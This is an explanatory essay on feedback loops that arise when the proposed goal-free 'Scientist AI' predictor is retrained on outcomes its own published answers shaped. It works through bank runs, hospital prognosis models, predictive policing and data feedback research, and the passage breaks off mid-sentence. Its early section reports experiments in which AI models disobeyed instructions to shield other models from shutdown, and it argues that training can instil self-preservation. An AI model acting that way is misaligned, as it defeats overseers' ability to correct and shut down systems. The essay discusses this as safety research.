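# When a predictive AI is retrained on outcomes its own answers influenced

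## The system, its training data and the loop between them

Scientist AI is a proposed AI system that answers questions about the world with probabilities and has no goals of its own. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and 2018 Turing Award winner, leads the work at the research organisation LawZero, where he is scientific director. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) set out the idea without equations, and *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) added definitions and theorems. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a non-technical overview from LawZero, describes the work as under way, with much left to do.

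A system like this is useful only if people act on its answers, and once they do, the answers affect what happens next. If engineers later train a new version on records of what happened, they train it partly on the effects of the old version's answers. The design was meant to rule out forecasts that come true because someone published them, but retraining could bring them back.

### Why build a predictor without goals

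Developers train today's large language models in two main stages. The network first learns to predict the next word of human-written text, and reinforcement learning then adjusts it toward responses that people rate highly. Bengio and his co-authors think both stages can give a network goals that nobody specified. People write with purposes, so a network that imitates them may pick up those purposes, including self-preservation. Reinforcement learning rewards an output for its effect on whoever rates it, so it already trains the network, in a small way, to influence people. And a capable system has reason to stay running and gather resources, because both help with almost any goal.

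In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Bengio pointed to experiments in which AI models disobeyed instructions in order to protect other models from shutdown. He finds this hard to explain as reward-seeking but easy to explain as imitation of people. He granted that nobody can guarantee that current methods will fail. His case rests on the stakes, and he does not accept even a 1% chance of something going very badly wrong.

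In the 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues break agency into three parts: intelligence, affordances (the range of actions open to a system) and goal-directedness. They argue that the dangers they fear require all three, so they keep the intelligence and limit the other two. The system can only return a probability. They call a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. On their account, a classifier trained by ordinary maximum likelihood has no such preference, but one trained with artificial double weight on one class does. To keep preferences from arising during training, they require consequence-invariance, which means that training must not select a network for the effects its answers have in the world.

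Bengio and his co-authors want to use the system for scientific work, for research on safer AI, and as a guardrail that estimates the chance that another AI's proposed action will do harm. Bengio now also plans to build agents on top of the same component. He told 80,000 Hours that his earlier presentations had focused on the non-agentic predictor and could have covered this point better.

### What the Predictor computes

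The core of the system is the Predictor, a neural network Q that takes a context x and a statement y and returns Q(y | x), the probability that y is true given x. For example, x might be "the bank has lost half its deposits" and y "the bank closes this year". The Predictor keeps no memory between queries, so its answer depends on the query alone.

Engineers train the system toward the Bayesian posterior, a target that is mathematically fixed in advance. A prior first gives a weight to every candidate theory of how the world works, dividing a theory's weight by 1,024 for every ten extra bits needed to describe it. Multiplying each weight by the probability of the observed data under that theory, then rescaling the weights to add up to one, gives the posterior. The answer to a question is the average of all the theories' answers, weighted by the posterior.

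Suppose, for example, that two theories about a type of bank have equal prior weight, and that each bank fails with probability 20% under one and 50% under the other. Two of the first ten banks fail. That record is about seven times as probable under the 20% theory as under the 50% theory (0.2² × 0.8⁸ against 0.5¹⁰), so the 20% theory ends up with 87% of the weight. The posterior probability that the next bank fails is then 0.87 × 20% + 0.13 × 50%, or about 24%.

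The real system would have to cover far more theories than anyone could list, so the network can only approximate the posterior. Dₙ is a dataset of n records, and Pₙ is the posterior that follows from it. More computing power brings Q closer to Pₙ, but bringing Pₙ closer to the truth takes better data. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor honest if it reports Pₙ faithfully and without strategy, and they accept that Pₙ can be wrong when the data are thin or the prior is bad. An honest Predictor can therefore still give wrong answers because of its dataset. Each training run uses one dataset, which stays fixed until the run ends.

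### Two kinds of training record

Before training, a step called contextualization rewrites the raw material as statements and marks each one as either a factual observation or a communication act. A factual observation records a direct measurement, the output of a computation that somebody ran, or a proven statement. A communication act records that someone said something, along with the source, venue and date. Communication act is the default, so it covers nearly everything people have written. Fornasiere and colleagues give the example of Ptolemy, who wrote that the Sun revolves around the Earth. His claim is false, but it is true that he wrote it, and the dataset holds only that true statement. Similarly, a newspaper's claim that a bank is about to collapse would enter as something the newspaper wrote. A bank closure logged by a bank supervisor's own systems could enter as a factual observation.

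When a record is a communication act, of the form "A asserted X", the training procedure must include "X is true" among the possible explanations, and the network must assign it a probability. A may have said X because it is true or for some other reason. Users then ask the network whether X is true, whereas a language model can only estimate what a person would write.

Suppose someone floods the internet with text claiming that the Earth is flat. According to Fornasiere and colleagues, an ordinary language model trained on that text would end up repeating the claim, whereas a network trained on contextualized records would mostly learn more about the people who make it. This benefit depends on further work, because Bengio and colleagues set out requirements for contextualization but give no finished algorithm. They also assume, with informal supporting arguments, that factual explanations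 will tend to beat explanations that only cover who said what.

### What users see

A layer of code called the Scaffold sits between the Predictor and its users. It either releases a probability, which may differ from the Predictor's raw output, or withholds one. The released answer is the probability that users see.

The Guardrail, which is part of the Scaffold, uses the Predictor to estimate the probability of a designated harm twice, once assuming the answer is released and once assuming it is withheld. If release raises the log-odds of the harm by a set threshold or more, the Scaffold withholds the answer. The designers choose the harm and the threshold, so the deployed system does take consequences into account. Bengio and his co-authors accept this because the Scaffold's criteria are explicit and auditors can inspect them, unlike a preference hidden in the network's weights.

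### Answers that change what they describe

A prediction is performative when releasing it changes the probability of what it predicts. The 2025 proposal gives the example of an election forecast that influences the result. The phenomenon is much older than machine learning. Fornasiere and colleagues connect it with the self-fulfilling prophecy in sociology, reflexivity in economics and the Lucas critique in macroeconomics. A prediction is self-fulfilling if releasing it moves the outcome toward what it predicted, and self-defeating if releasing it moves the outcome away.

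In an invented example, a regulator asks the system what share of banks of a certain type will fail in the coming year, and the system publishes its answer. If it publishes 30% or less, depositors stay calm and 10% of the banks fail. If it publishes 70% or more, depositors rush to withdraw, banks that have lent the money out cannot repay everyone at once, and 90% fail. For answers between 30% and 70%, the failure rate rises in a straight line from 10% to 90%. If the system publishes nothing, 20% fail.

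The response curve, f(q), gives the real frequency of an outcome for each released answer q. In this example, f(q) is 10% up to q = 30%, 2q − 50% between q = 30% and q = 70%, and 90% from q = 70% upward. If the system releases no answer, the frequency is 20%, a value specified separately from the curve.

| Released answer | Banks that fail | Error of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| none | 20% | – |
| 10% | 10% | none |
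| 20% | 10% | 10 points too high |
| 40% | 30% | 10 points too high |
| 50% | 50% | none |
| 60% | 70% | 10 points too low |
| 80% | 90% | 10 points too low |
| 90% | 90% | none |

If the system announces 90%, then 90% of the banks fail, so checking the forecast against the outcome reveals no error. Without the announcement, only 20% would have failed, so it caused seventy additional failures per hundred banks. A forecast of 20% would be accurate only if nobody heard it. Releasing it would calm depositors, and fewer than 20% of the banks would fail.

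A fixed point is an answer that is correct once released, so that q = f(q). The example has fixed points at 10% and 90%, on the flat parts of the curve, and at 50%, on the slope, where q = 2q − 50%. Predictions of 10% and 90% would both be accurate, so accuracy alone is no basis for choosing between a year in which 10% of the banks fail and one in which 90% do. The stability of the three fixed points determines which one repeated retraining would approach.

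A response curve without jumps always has at least one fixed point, because f(q) cannot be below q at 0% or above it at 100%, so the two must be equal somewhere from 0% to 100%. A curve with a jump may have none. Suppose the government rescues these banks whenever the announced figure is 50% or more, so that 20% fail, and otherwise leaves them alone, so that 80% fail. Every answer below 50% is then too low, and every answer from 50% up is too high. The smallest possible error is 30 points, which the system gets by announcing 50%.

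Bengio and colleagues build the fixed-point condition into the Scaffold. They require that a released value q satisfy

q = Q(y | x, do(released answer = q)).

The notation do(·) marks an intervention, in which someone sets the released answer to q from outside, so its value gives no evidence about earlier events. The formula requires q to equal the probability the Predictor gives after allowing for the effect of publishing q. If several values pass this test, as in the bank example, the Scaffold picks among them by explicit criteria, such as a lower predicted probability of harm. If none passes, the Scaffold can release a value that comes close.

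For the banks, the harm criterion favours announcing 10%. Compared with saying nothing, announcing 90% multiplies the odds of failure by 36 (from 1:4 to 9:1), while announcing 10% lowers them. Fornasiere and colleagues mention a different rule: choose the answer that commits the least about the future. On a natural reading, that rule picks 50%, the least informative probability, and half the banks fail. The choice of rule therefore affects how many banks fail, even when every candidate answer is accurate.

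All of these safeguards rely on the Predictor's own estimate of the response curve. If the estimate is wrong, an answer can pass the Scaffold's test and still be false once published, or the Guardrail can allow an answer that starts a run on the banks. The Predictor has to learn this estimate from its training dataset.

### Where the loop opens

In the 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues defend the design partly by arguing that training works on a static dataset, with "no feedback loop with the outside world". This is right for a single training run, because the dataset is complete before the run starts and the finished Predictor cannot affect the run that produced it.

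A Predictor whose data stop in March has no records from April. Anyone who wants current answers will eventually add new records and retrain, which the 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues allows. If people observe the consequences of released answers, these may enter a later run "only as ordinary contextualized observations in a future enlarged dataset." Answers from one run can therefore influence the training data for the next. This creates a feedback loop across runs, although no single run contains one.

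In the bank example, the loop begins with a dataset that happens to cover crisis years, and the Predictor trained on it returns 80%. The Scaffold lacks a good estimate of the response curve, so it releases that figure unchanged. Depositors read it and withdraw their money, and ninety of a hundred banks fail. The supervisor logs each closure, and the logs enter the next dataset as factual observations, while newspaper coverage of the panic enters as communication acts. Engineers then train a new Predictor on the enlarged dataset, the regulator asks it the same question, and its answer goes out to the same depositors.

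At least in the form described so far, contextualization offers no protection at this point, because it keeps false claims from being taken as facts, and the ninety closures really happened.

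## How an answer changes the data recorded afterwards

An answer can affect the next dataset by changing what people do, as when depositors read a forecast and withdraw their money. It can also decide what officials look at, so that they record some events and miss others. Writers and other AI models can copy it into text that engineers later collect, and it can change what users ask next. These four routes affect the data differently, so a remedy for one may do nothing for another. In all four cases, ordinary records describe what happened but omit whether an answer had already been given.

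### People act on the answer and the outcome changes

Researchers have studied this effect most fully in medicine. Hospitals use outcome prediction models, which use a patient's characteristics to estimate the probability of an event such as surviving six months, and clinicians often treat patients above some threshold differently from those below it. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that such a model can harm patients and still look accurate.

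Their hypothetical example rests on realistic medical assumptions. A hospital gives palliative radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so the hospital decides to reserve it for the patients likely to live longest. Researchers train a model on past records to predict six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner on average, so the hospital stops giving them radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones, so the hospital has withdrawn it from the patients it helped most.

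With invented figures, and equal numbers of patients in the two groups, the sequence could run like this:

| | Slow-growing tumours | Fast-growing tumours |
|---|---|---|
| Survival while the hospital treats everyone | 60% | 40% |
| Prediction of the first model | 60% | 40% |
| Survival once the hospital treats only patients above 50% | 60% | 20% |
| Prediction of the retrained model | 60% | 20% |

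Hospitals mostly judge these models by how well they rank patients, which is called discrimination. The usual measure is the AUC, the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting half. In this example, the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 after the hospital adopts the model, entirely because more patients with fast-growing tumours die, which widens the gap in survival between them and the other patients.

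Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove, in a deliberately simple setting, that this can happen quite generally. The hospital used to treat either everyone or no one, the model uses one yes-or-no feature, and clinicians now treat the patients whose predicted probability exceeds a threshold. If the treatment makes the predicted outcome more likely in both groups, the AUC cannot fall after deployment. If the hospital used to treat everyone, a rising AUC for survival means that the patients who lost the treatment are doing worse, but if it used to treat no one, the same rise means that some patients now get a treatment that helps them. In their simulations, which cover a range of plausible treatment effects, the AUC sometimes rises by more than 0.1 while patients are harmed.

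A different check is whether the model is calibrated, meaning, for example, that 40% of the patients to whom it gives a 40% chance of survival do survive. The first model in the table fails this check after deployment, because it gave patients with fast-growing tumours a 40% chance and only 20% of them lived. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated on the old data stays calibrated after deployment only if, for each group of patients, either the treatment did not change or the treatment makes no difference. A model that is calibrated both before and after deployment has therefore had no effect on outcomes. A loss of calibration is a sign that the model influenced outcomes, but that influence may have been good or bad.

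Retraining removes that sign of harm. The retrained model gives patients with fast-growing tumours a 20% chance of survival, the hospital goes on refusing them radiotherapy, and 20% survive. The model is now calibrated both before and after its own deployment, which by the same reasoning means that deploying it changed nothing. That is true, because the harm happened a round earlier. The check that would have exposed the problem in the first round therefore passes in every later round.

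Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, describe a similar loop in a hypothetical model used to decide who may go on ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A model trained on records from 2015 to 2020 gives a patient with severe lung failure and an earlier stem-cell transplant a 9% chance of survival. The hospital refuses ECMO below 10%, so from 2020 to 2025 such patients go without it and die, and the retrained model gives them 0%. ECMO machines may have improved in those years, but the records can't show whether they would have helped these patients, because none of them received ECMO.

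A prediction can also lead people to prevent the outcome it predicts. Suppose a model warns that a patient with sepsis will have dangerously low blood pressure within six hours, and clinicians prevent it with fluids and hydrocortisone. The warning then looks like a false alarm, and a useful model seems to overestimate risk. If engineers retrained on those records without accounting for the treatment, the next model would rate such patients as low risk, even though their safety depended on the warning.

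These medical examples are arguments and simulations, and none followed a real model through several retrainings in a hospital. A classic school experiment, which Owen King and Mayli Mertens describe in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction* (2023), measured the effect of a prediction on its outcome more directly. In 1968 Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson reported that they had given an intelligence test to every child in an elementary school and told teachers that it had identified children about to make unusual gains. They had actually chosen those children, about 20% of the pupils, at random. Eight months later the named children had gained significantly more IQ points than the others. King and Mertens add that a later review cautions against overstating the size of such effects.

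The researchers could trace the gains to the prediction because they had kept the list of names. The test scores alone would show only that some children improved more than others. Likewise, the record of a bank closure or hospital death is accurate but doesn't include the forecast. A hospital may also record which treatment a patient received, which helps, but it may not record why doctors chose it. The article *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests separating out the decisions that doctors made without an AI prediction, or the cases where they treated a patient despite a poor prognosis from the AI. Analysts can do this only if someone recorded the prediction.

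### Causing an outcome and merely being believed

A bank can close after a gloomy forecast without the forecast having caused the closure. According to King and Mertens, a prediction fulfils itself only if someone treats it as credible, someone uses it, the thing it concerns is sensitive to that use, and the predicted outcome comes about for that reason. Believing the prediction meets only the first of these conditions.

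Suppose three banks close in the year after the system publishes its 80% forecast. Northern was sound and closed only because depositors believed the forecast and withdrew their money. Harbour had bad loans that would have closed it in December, but a run closed it in March. Valley's depositors also believed the forecast and meant to withdraw, but loan losses closed the bank first. In King and Mertens's terms, the forecast is transformative for Northern, where it changed the outcome, and operative for Harbour, where it brought about a closure that would have happened anyway. It is self-securing for Valley, where it would have guaranteed the closure but played no part in it.

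The supervisor's log has the same kind of entry for all three. In the earlier example, at least seventy of the ninety closures were like Northern's, but the log doesn't show which ones.

The bank in Harbour's case was already doomed. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* argues that even predictions of this kind get in the way of learning, because they change how the outcome came about. King and Mertens discuss coma patients who die after doctors predict a poor outcome from neurological tests and withdraw life support. The prediction was right if the patient would have died anyway and wrong if the patient would have recovered, but the death looks the same in both cases.

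*Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity* (Harel, 2026) gives a stricter account, in which people must believe the prediction, their belief must explain how they react, and their reaction must be sufficient for the outcome. Harel also objects to definitions that depend on what would have happened without the prediction, because nobody can observe that. He proposes comparing successive predictions from the same theory. If they were false before people reacted and true afterwards, he counts that as evidence of a self-fulfilling effect.

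A before-and-after comparison is practical, but weak evidence on its own. If bank failures rise from 20% to 90% in the year the system first publishes a forecast, a recession that began that year could also explain the rise. Van Amsterdam and colleagues raise this objection to before-and-after comparisons in hospitals, and prefer a trial that gives randomly selected care-givers access to the model. So it seems hard to retrain the system without the unobservable comparison that Harel wants to avoid.

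### The answer decides what anyone observes

In the cases so far, the answer changed what happened, and people recorded the result. An answer can also affect the data only by changing where people look. The standard example is predictive policing, in which software forecasts where crime will happen, police patrol there, and the crimes they find become the software's next training data.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, use an urn of coloured balls to model how crime forecasts affect later crime records. Their model city has two regions and one police officer. Red balls stand for crimes recorded in region A, and black balls for those in region B. Each morning the department draws a ball, sends the officer to the matching region and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime there, the department adds another ball of that colour.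 The share of red balls is both the forecast for region A and the chance that the officer is sent there.

Suppose first that the two regions have the same crime rate. The urn settles at a random share of red balls that depends on the balls it started with. This share can be far from the half that would match the equal crime rates. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every long-run share from 0% to 100% is equally likely. If it starts with 609 red and 379 black, the share stays close to 62% red, so the historical imbalance persists.

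The result is worse when the crime rates differ. If an officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to region A and 11% of visits to region B, the urn eventually sends the officer to region B with probability 1. Region B gains balls slightly faster, so it gets more visits and then still more balls, while the urn receives less and less data about region A. Ensign and colleagues assume that an officer who is present finds crime at the true rate, so every record is accurate and the error comes entirely from crimes that go unrecorded because no officer was there.

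Residents' crime reports do not depend on patrols, so including them weakens the feedback loop but does not remove it. For the two Oakland regions with the most recorded incidents, estimated drug-use rates would justify sending 56.7% of patrols to the busier one. The urn formula gives about 60% when reported and discovered crimes have equal weight, but simulated patrols always go to that region when only discovered crimes are counted.

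To correct the data, Ensign and colleagues propose discarding records in proportion to how likely the patrol was. If the system sends the officer to region A on 90% of days and to region B on the other 10%, the department drops 90% of the crimes discovered in A and 10% of those discovered in B. If the two regions have equal crime rates, they then contribute equally to the data, since 0.9 × 0.1 equals 0.1 × 0.9. Survey statisticians make the same correction when they weight each response by the inverse of its chance of selection.

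The authors also applied this filter to the inputs of PredPol, a commercial forecasting program, in simulations based on Oakland data. The patrol shares then fluctuated around the right ratio, though still noisily, whereas without the filter they varied widely from run to run and did not settle at that ratio. The method depends on discovered and reported crimes tracking the true rates, and the authors expect their solutions might fail otherwise.

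An ordinary crime record contains the place, date and offence, but the correction also requires the probability that the system would send an officer there that day. That probability must be above zero, because no weighting can make up for missing data from a region that nobody visits. Much of the error in the urn model comes from storing only a count of crimes. If the department also logged visits where the officer found no crime, it could divide crimes by visits and recover the 10% and 11% crime rates, as long as the officer still went to both regions often enough.

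A Scientist AI could set off the same process without changing any bank's finances. Suppose a supervisor sends examiners only to the forty banks that the system rates most likely to be hiding losses, and they find hidden losses at thirty. Each finding could enter the next dataset as a factual observation. If the dataset omits how the supervisor chose the banks, a later Predictor will be trained on the thirty findings without any information that the banks outside the forty were never examined.

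King and Mertens show how hard such errors are to notice. In their thought experiment, a software bug makes crime forecasts essentially random, and police captains in the same city use them differently. Captain Deployment sends extra officers to the predicted hotspots. The officers record more crime there, so she concludes that the forecasts work. Captain Rotation uses the forecasts only to share out the difficult patrols among her officers, without changing the amount of patrolling in each area. At the end of the month, she sees that the forecasts did not match the crime figures and starts looking for the fault. Only she could discover the error, because her use of the forecasts did not affect the data.

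### The answer comes back as text

Once people publish an answer, others repeat it. In an early case, Google researchers worried that their translation system was training on its own translations, which users had put online, so they began watermarking its output. Taori and Hashimoto (2022) describe this case in *Data Feedback Loops* and build a general model of the process.

Their setup starts with a dataset that people have labelled, such as tagged photographs. In each round, people add m new labelled examples, the current model labels another k, and engineers retrain it on everything collected so far. Whether the dataset drifts depends on how the model chooses labels when it is uncertain. Suppose a set of photographs gives no clue whether each health worker is a doctor or a nurse, and two thirds of the existing tags are "nurse". A model that always picks the most likely label tags every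 new photograph "nurse", so the imbalance grows with each round. A model that picks labels at random in the proportions it has learned tags two thirds of them "nurse", so the proportions stay the same.

Taori and Hashimoto call the gap between a model's bias and that of its training data the calibration error, δ. They prove that if this error does not grow with the dataset, total bias never exceeds δ × (m + k)/m, however many rounds follow, where m and k are the numbers of new labels that people and the model add each round. When the model supplies four of every five new labels, this factor is 5, so an error of 2 percentage points can grow to at most 10. The limit exists because people's labels keep counteracting the model's bias. If people add no labels, m is zero and the guarantee no longer applies. Researchers usually have this setting in mind when they speak of model collapse, the loss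 of quality and variety that can follow when generative models train on the output of earlier ones.

The experiments mostly follow the theory. In an image set that was half dogs, the share the model labelled "dog" rose by only 0.8 percentage points when the model supplied 80% of new labels, and by 0.3 when it supplied half. Overall accuracy improved in both cases because the dataset was growing. In photographs of activities such as cooking, the starting error was much larger. About 70% of the people in the chosen categories had the label "female", but the first model predicted it 90% of the time. After 16 rounds, the model predicted it 97% or 95% of the time, depending on how many of the new labels it had supplied.

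They also had GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, complete sentences over 13 rounds, and counted quotation marks as a sign of repetitive text. The average count rose from 0.4 to 0.6 when the model sampled its words at random, and from 2.5 to 5.7 when it searched for the most likely sentence. The second result exceeded the theoretical limit, which they attributed to that method having no calibration guarantee.

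Taori and Hashimoto deliberately exclude cases where a prediction changes the outcome. A model's tag on a photograph doesn't change whether the woman in it is a doctor, so a person who looks again can correct the label, and enough new labels from people keep the error small. But if a forecast that a bank will fail causes it to close, the record of the closure is accurate, and collecting more observations of this kind only adds more records of the forecast's effect. Fresh human data can therefore fix the problem of copied text but not that of changed outcomes.

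Contextualization should help with copying, because it records each article as a communication act. But if five newspapers repeat the system's forecast that most of these banks will fail, the network may count the articles as five independent pieces of evidence. Suppose the odds that the banks are in trouble are even, and that an independent article is three times as likely to predict failure if they are in trouble as if they are sound. Five independent articles would raise the odds to 243 to 1. If all five took the claim from the system, the odds should stay even, because the system based its forecast on records that are still in the dataset.

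To get this right, the network needs information about where the newspapers got the claim. The details stored with a communication act identify the newspaper but not necessarily the origin of its story. The connection is clear if an article names the system and quotes its figure, but it may not be if the article attributes the forecast to "analysts" or was written by another AI model. Editors may also print a forecast without believing it. Harel imagines a prediction about how many newspaper articles will report on science, which comes true because editors report the prediction itself, thinking only that it will interest readers. He does not count this as self-fulfilling reactivity, since nobody acted on a belief in the prediction, but the articles still change the dataset.

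The Predictor returns a probability, but people who repeat its answers will often round it up to a certainty, just as a model that picks the likeliest label rounds 67% up to "nurse". A journalist might turn an 80% forecast into "these banks will fail", and that sentence then enters the next dataset. If depositors read it and withdraw their money, the dataset will contain both the confident articles and the closures that followed. A later Predictor trained on this data could then give more weight to these newspapers' next warning, because they appear to be good at foreseeing bank failures.

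### Users ask different questions next

Taori and Hashimoto assume that a model's outputs never affect which inputs it receives. This is reasonable for photo tagging, because people go on taking the same kinds of photographs however the software tags them, but much less so for a system whose users read an answer and then decide what to ask next. Taori and Hashimoto define calibration error for one fixed mix of inputs, so their limit no longer applies once the mix changes.

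There is less evidence for this route. The closest case Taori and Hashimoto mention comes from recommendation systems, where earlier work found that optimising strictly for accuracy can crowd out minority groups, who then stop using the platform and so stop producing data.

A regulator might ask a question-answering system about two types of bank and get estimates of 80% for small lenders and 15% for savings banks. The regulator then spends the next year on the lenders, asking follow-up questions, commissioning studies and publishing the results, so the next dataset contains hundreds of reports on lenders and very few on savings banks. The reports may all be accurate, and if the regulator chose what to study only by type of bank, the estimate for each type need not be biased. But if 15% was too low, the new data will contain little to correct it.

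Earlier answers can also enter later questions, because users remember them even though the Predictor has no memory of them. Someone who has read the 80% figure may then ask, "Given that small lenders are in serious trouble, how likely is Northern to close?" The earlier answer is now a premise in the context x, and the network returns a probability conditional on it. That probability may be correct for the question asked. But if the user publishes both figures, they look like findings that support each other, although the second assumed the first. This can happen within a single deployment, before any retraining.

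If developers store the queries, they record each question and its answer, but not what prompted the user to ask. If an answer makes a topic seem settled and nobody asks about it again, the record contains no later questions on that topic.

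## What a network can learn from data its own answers have shaped

If the bank supervisor starts logging the system's forecasts next to the closures, the next dataset will show that the system published a forecast of 80% and that ninety of a hundred small lenders failed. Nobody can tell from these two facts whether the forecast caused the failures. The lenders may have been so weak that 90% would have failed anyway, or perhaps only 20% would have failed and the forecast started the run that closed the rest.

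Each entry in the log has the same probability under both explanations, because under either one a small lender fails with probability 90% in a year with an 80% forecast. The log therefore doesn't change the prior odds between them, and a thousand more years like this one wouldn't either. Statisticians call an effect identifiable when enough data, together with stated assumptions, would leave only one possible value for it. The effect of this forecast is not identifiable from these records.

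*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) reports an experiment whose records have a similar ambiguity. The 201 participants faced the same choice in each of five rounds, and after each round they saw an AI's prediction, their own choice and the outcome. The AI's accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2% because the participants adapted to it, although its way of making predictions never changed. Someone with only the accuracy figures might well conclude that the AI had improved. The experimenters knew it hadn't, because they had set the prediction policy themselves.

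### A causal model of predictions and outcomes

*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) works out when the effect of a prediction can be learned from data. Its causal graph has three variables: the features X of a case, the prediction Ŷ and the outcome Y. An arrow runs from X to Ŷ because a model f computes the prediction from the features. Another runs from X to Y. The third runs from Ŷ to Y and makes the prediction performative. In the bank example, X is the type and condition of a bank, Ŷ is the released answer and Y is whether the bank fails.

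They want to learn the quantity

M(x, ŷ) = E[Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = ŷ)],

which is the average outcome for a case with features x if someone sets the prediction to ŷ. For a fixed x, this is the response curve. It stays the same when engineers replace one model with another, whereas the ordinary statistical link between X and Y does not.

The graph includes no hidden common cause of the prediction and the outcome, and no effect of predictions on X. It therefore covers cases where people act on an answer, but not cases where answers change where officials look or what users ask next.

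### When nobody records the answer

If the dataset has no column for Ŷ, a network can only learn how Y depends on X. That link is an average over the answers people received:

P(Y | X) = Σ P(Y | X, Ŷ = ŷ) × P(Ŷ = ŷ | X), summed over the possible answers ŷ.

The last factor describes the old system's behaviour, so it changes when the system changes. If small lenders always received a forecast of 80%, the sum has a single term, and the next Predictor learns that 90% of small lenders fail, as if the effect of the forecast were a property of small lenders.

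The mistake becomes visible only when the answer changes. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues measure it for a simple case where the outcome is some function of X plus α times the prediction. They train a model on data collected under one predictor and test it on data collected under another. For squared error, their result implies an extra error of exactly α² times the average squared gap between the two predictors' answers. If α is 0.5 and the answers differ by 40 points, the model is off by 20 points. The error is larger in the bank example, which isn't linear. If the system stops publishing forecasts, 20% of the lenders fail, and the Predictor's 90% is wrong by 70 points.

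The extra error is zero if predictions have no effect on outcomes or if the new answers equal the old ones. Similarly, the retrained hospital model passed its calibration check because doctors kept treating the same patients.

### When the answer is on record and varies

Suppose that the log includes the forecast, and that two groups of ten banks look the same in the recorded data. The system published a forecast of 80% for one group and 20% for the other, for reasons unrelated to the banks. Nine banks fail in the 80% group and one fails in the 20% group, as we would expect from the response curve.

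If forecasts make no difference, both groups share one failure rate, and the rate that fits best is 50%. The results then have probability 0.5²⁰. If the rates are really 90% and 10%, the results have probability 0.9¹⁸ × 0.1², which is about 1,570 times higher. Two explanations that started with equal weight would end up at roughly 99.9% and 0.1% after only twenty banks. (This treats the failures as independent of one another once the forecast is out, which is generous for banks in a panic.)

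The comparison works because of overlap, which means that similar cases received different answers or no answer. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that overlap makes the effect identifiable for every answer the old system had some chance of giving in that context. The effect of a 50% forecast can't be inferred from data on 20% and 80% forecasts without assuming a shape for the curve between them. The variation in answers also has to be unrelated to the banks' prospects. If officials had published the gloomier figure for the group they were privately worried about, the comparison would prove very little.

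### When the answer is on record but never varies

A Predictor with no memory will normally give the same answer to the same question, so we should not expect overlap by default. Suppose the system publishes an 80% chance of failure for every small lender and 15% for every savings bank, and then 90% of the lenders and 10% of the savings banks fail.

| Case | Banks that fail | If only the type of bank matters | If only the forecast matters |
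|---|---|---|---|
| Small lenders, forecast 80% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Savings banks, forecast 15% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Small lenders, forecast 15% | never happened | 90% | 10% |
| Savings banks, forecast 80% | never happened | 10% | 90% |

The two explanations make the same predictions for everything in the log, and many mixtures of the two fit it just as well. Outside the log, the two explanations make completely different predictions in every case.

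Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that the data cannot identify the true relationship M whenever predictions affect outcomes and the deployed model f is a deterministic function of X. Their proof constructs an alternative, h(x, ŷ) = M(x, f(x)), which replaces the prediction ŷ with the one the old model would have made. In the old data the two predictions are always identical, so h and M fit equally well. Under a new model, h and M can differ. They compare the problem to fitting a regression with two perfectly correlated variables, where no amount of data can separate the variables' effects.

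Logging the answer is therefore necessary but not sufficient. The survey *Performative Prediction* (2023) makes the same point, describes identifiability as an important practical obstacle when working with observational data, and suggests looking for tests of performativity that don't depend on full causal identification.

### Three ways the effect can become learnable

The most dependable way to learn how a system's answers affect outcomes is to randomise the answers slightly. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues give the example of adding a little random noise to each answer, as some privacy methods already do. If the noise could in principle take any value, the data identify the whole response curve, meaning how outcomes change across all possible answers. If the noise is bounded, they identify the curve only near the answers the system usually gives. The drawback is that somebody has to receive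 the randomised answers. A lender would have to set interest rates partly at random to find out how they affect repayment, and Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that regulation currently prevents this.

Scientist AI may already have a little randomness. Bengio and colleagues allow the Predictor to answer by averaging over a small set of randomly sampled explanations, so two identical questions could get slightly different answers. It is unclear how much they would differ, and the Scaffold might round the difference away.

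An analyst can also separate the prediction's effect from the inputs' direct effect when the old model was more complicated than the direct effect. Let x measure a bank's bad loans, and suppose the true outcome is x + 0.5ŷ, where ŷ is the old model's prediction. If ŷ = x, the outcome is always 1.5x, and any two weights on x and ŷ that add up to 1.5 fit the data. But if ŷ = x + x², the outcome is 1.5x + 0.5x². An analyst who assumes that the direct effect of bad loans is linear can conclude that the x² term came through the prediction, which fixes the prediction's weight at 0.5. This estimate depends on the assumption of linearity being correct.

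Rounding can also help reveal a forecast's effect on the outcome. If the system rounds its forecasts to the nearest ten points, a bank estimated at 44% receives 40% and one estimated at 46% receives 50%. The two banks are almost alike, so a jump in failure rates at the 45% cut-off suggests that the forecast affected the outcome. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. It works only if everything else about the banks changes smoothly across the cut-off, and it measures the effect only near the cut-off unless the effects of X and Ŷ add together.

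### What happened in the experiments

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested this on 195,665 records of people's characteristics and incomes from a 2018 Census survey in California. The records were real, but the researchers simulated the effect of the predictions, so they knew the true effect. They trained one predictor on the actual incomes and another on randomly shuffled incomes, so the two disagreed strongly. They then trained a model on data generated under the first predictor and tested it on data generated under the second, repeating the procedure ten times.

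In the hard case, the old predictor was a linear function of a person's features. The model received both the features and the prediction, and it learned that the outcome equals (1 + α) times the prediction. It therefore attributed the whole outcome to the prediction, including the part due to the person's features.

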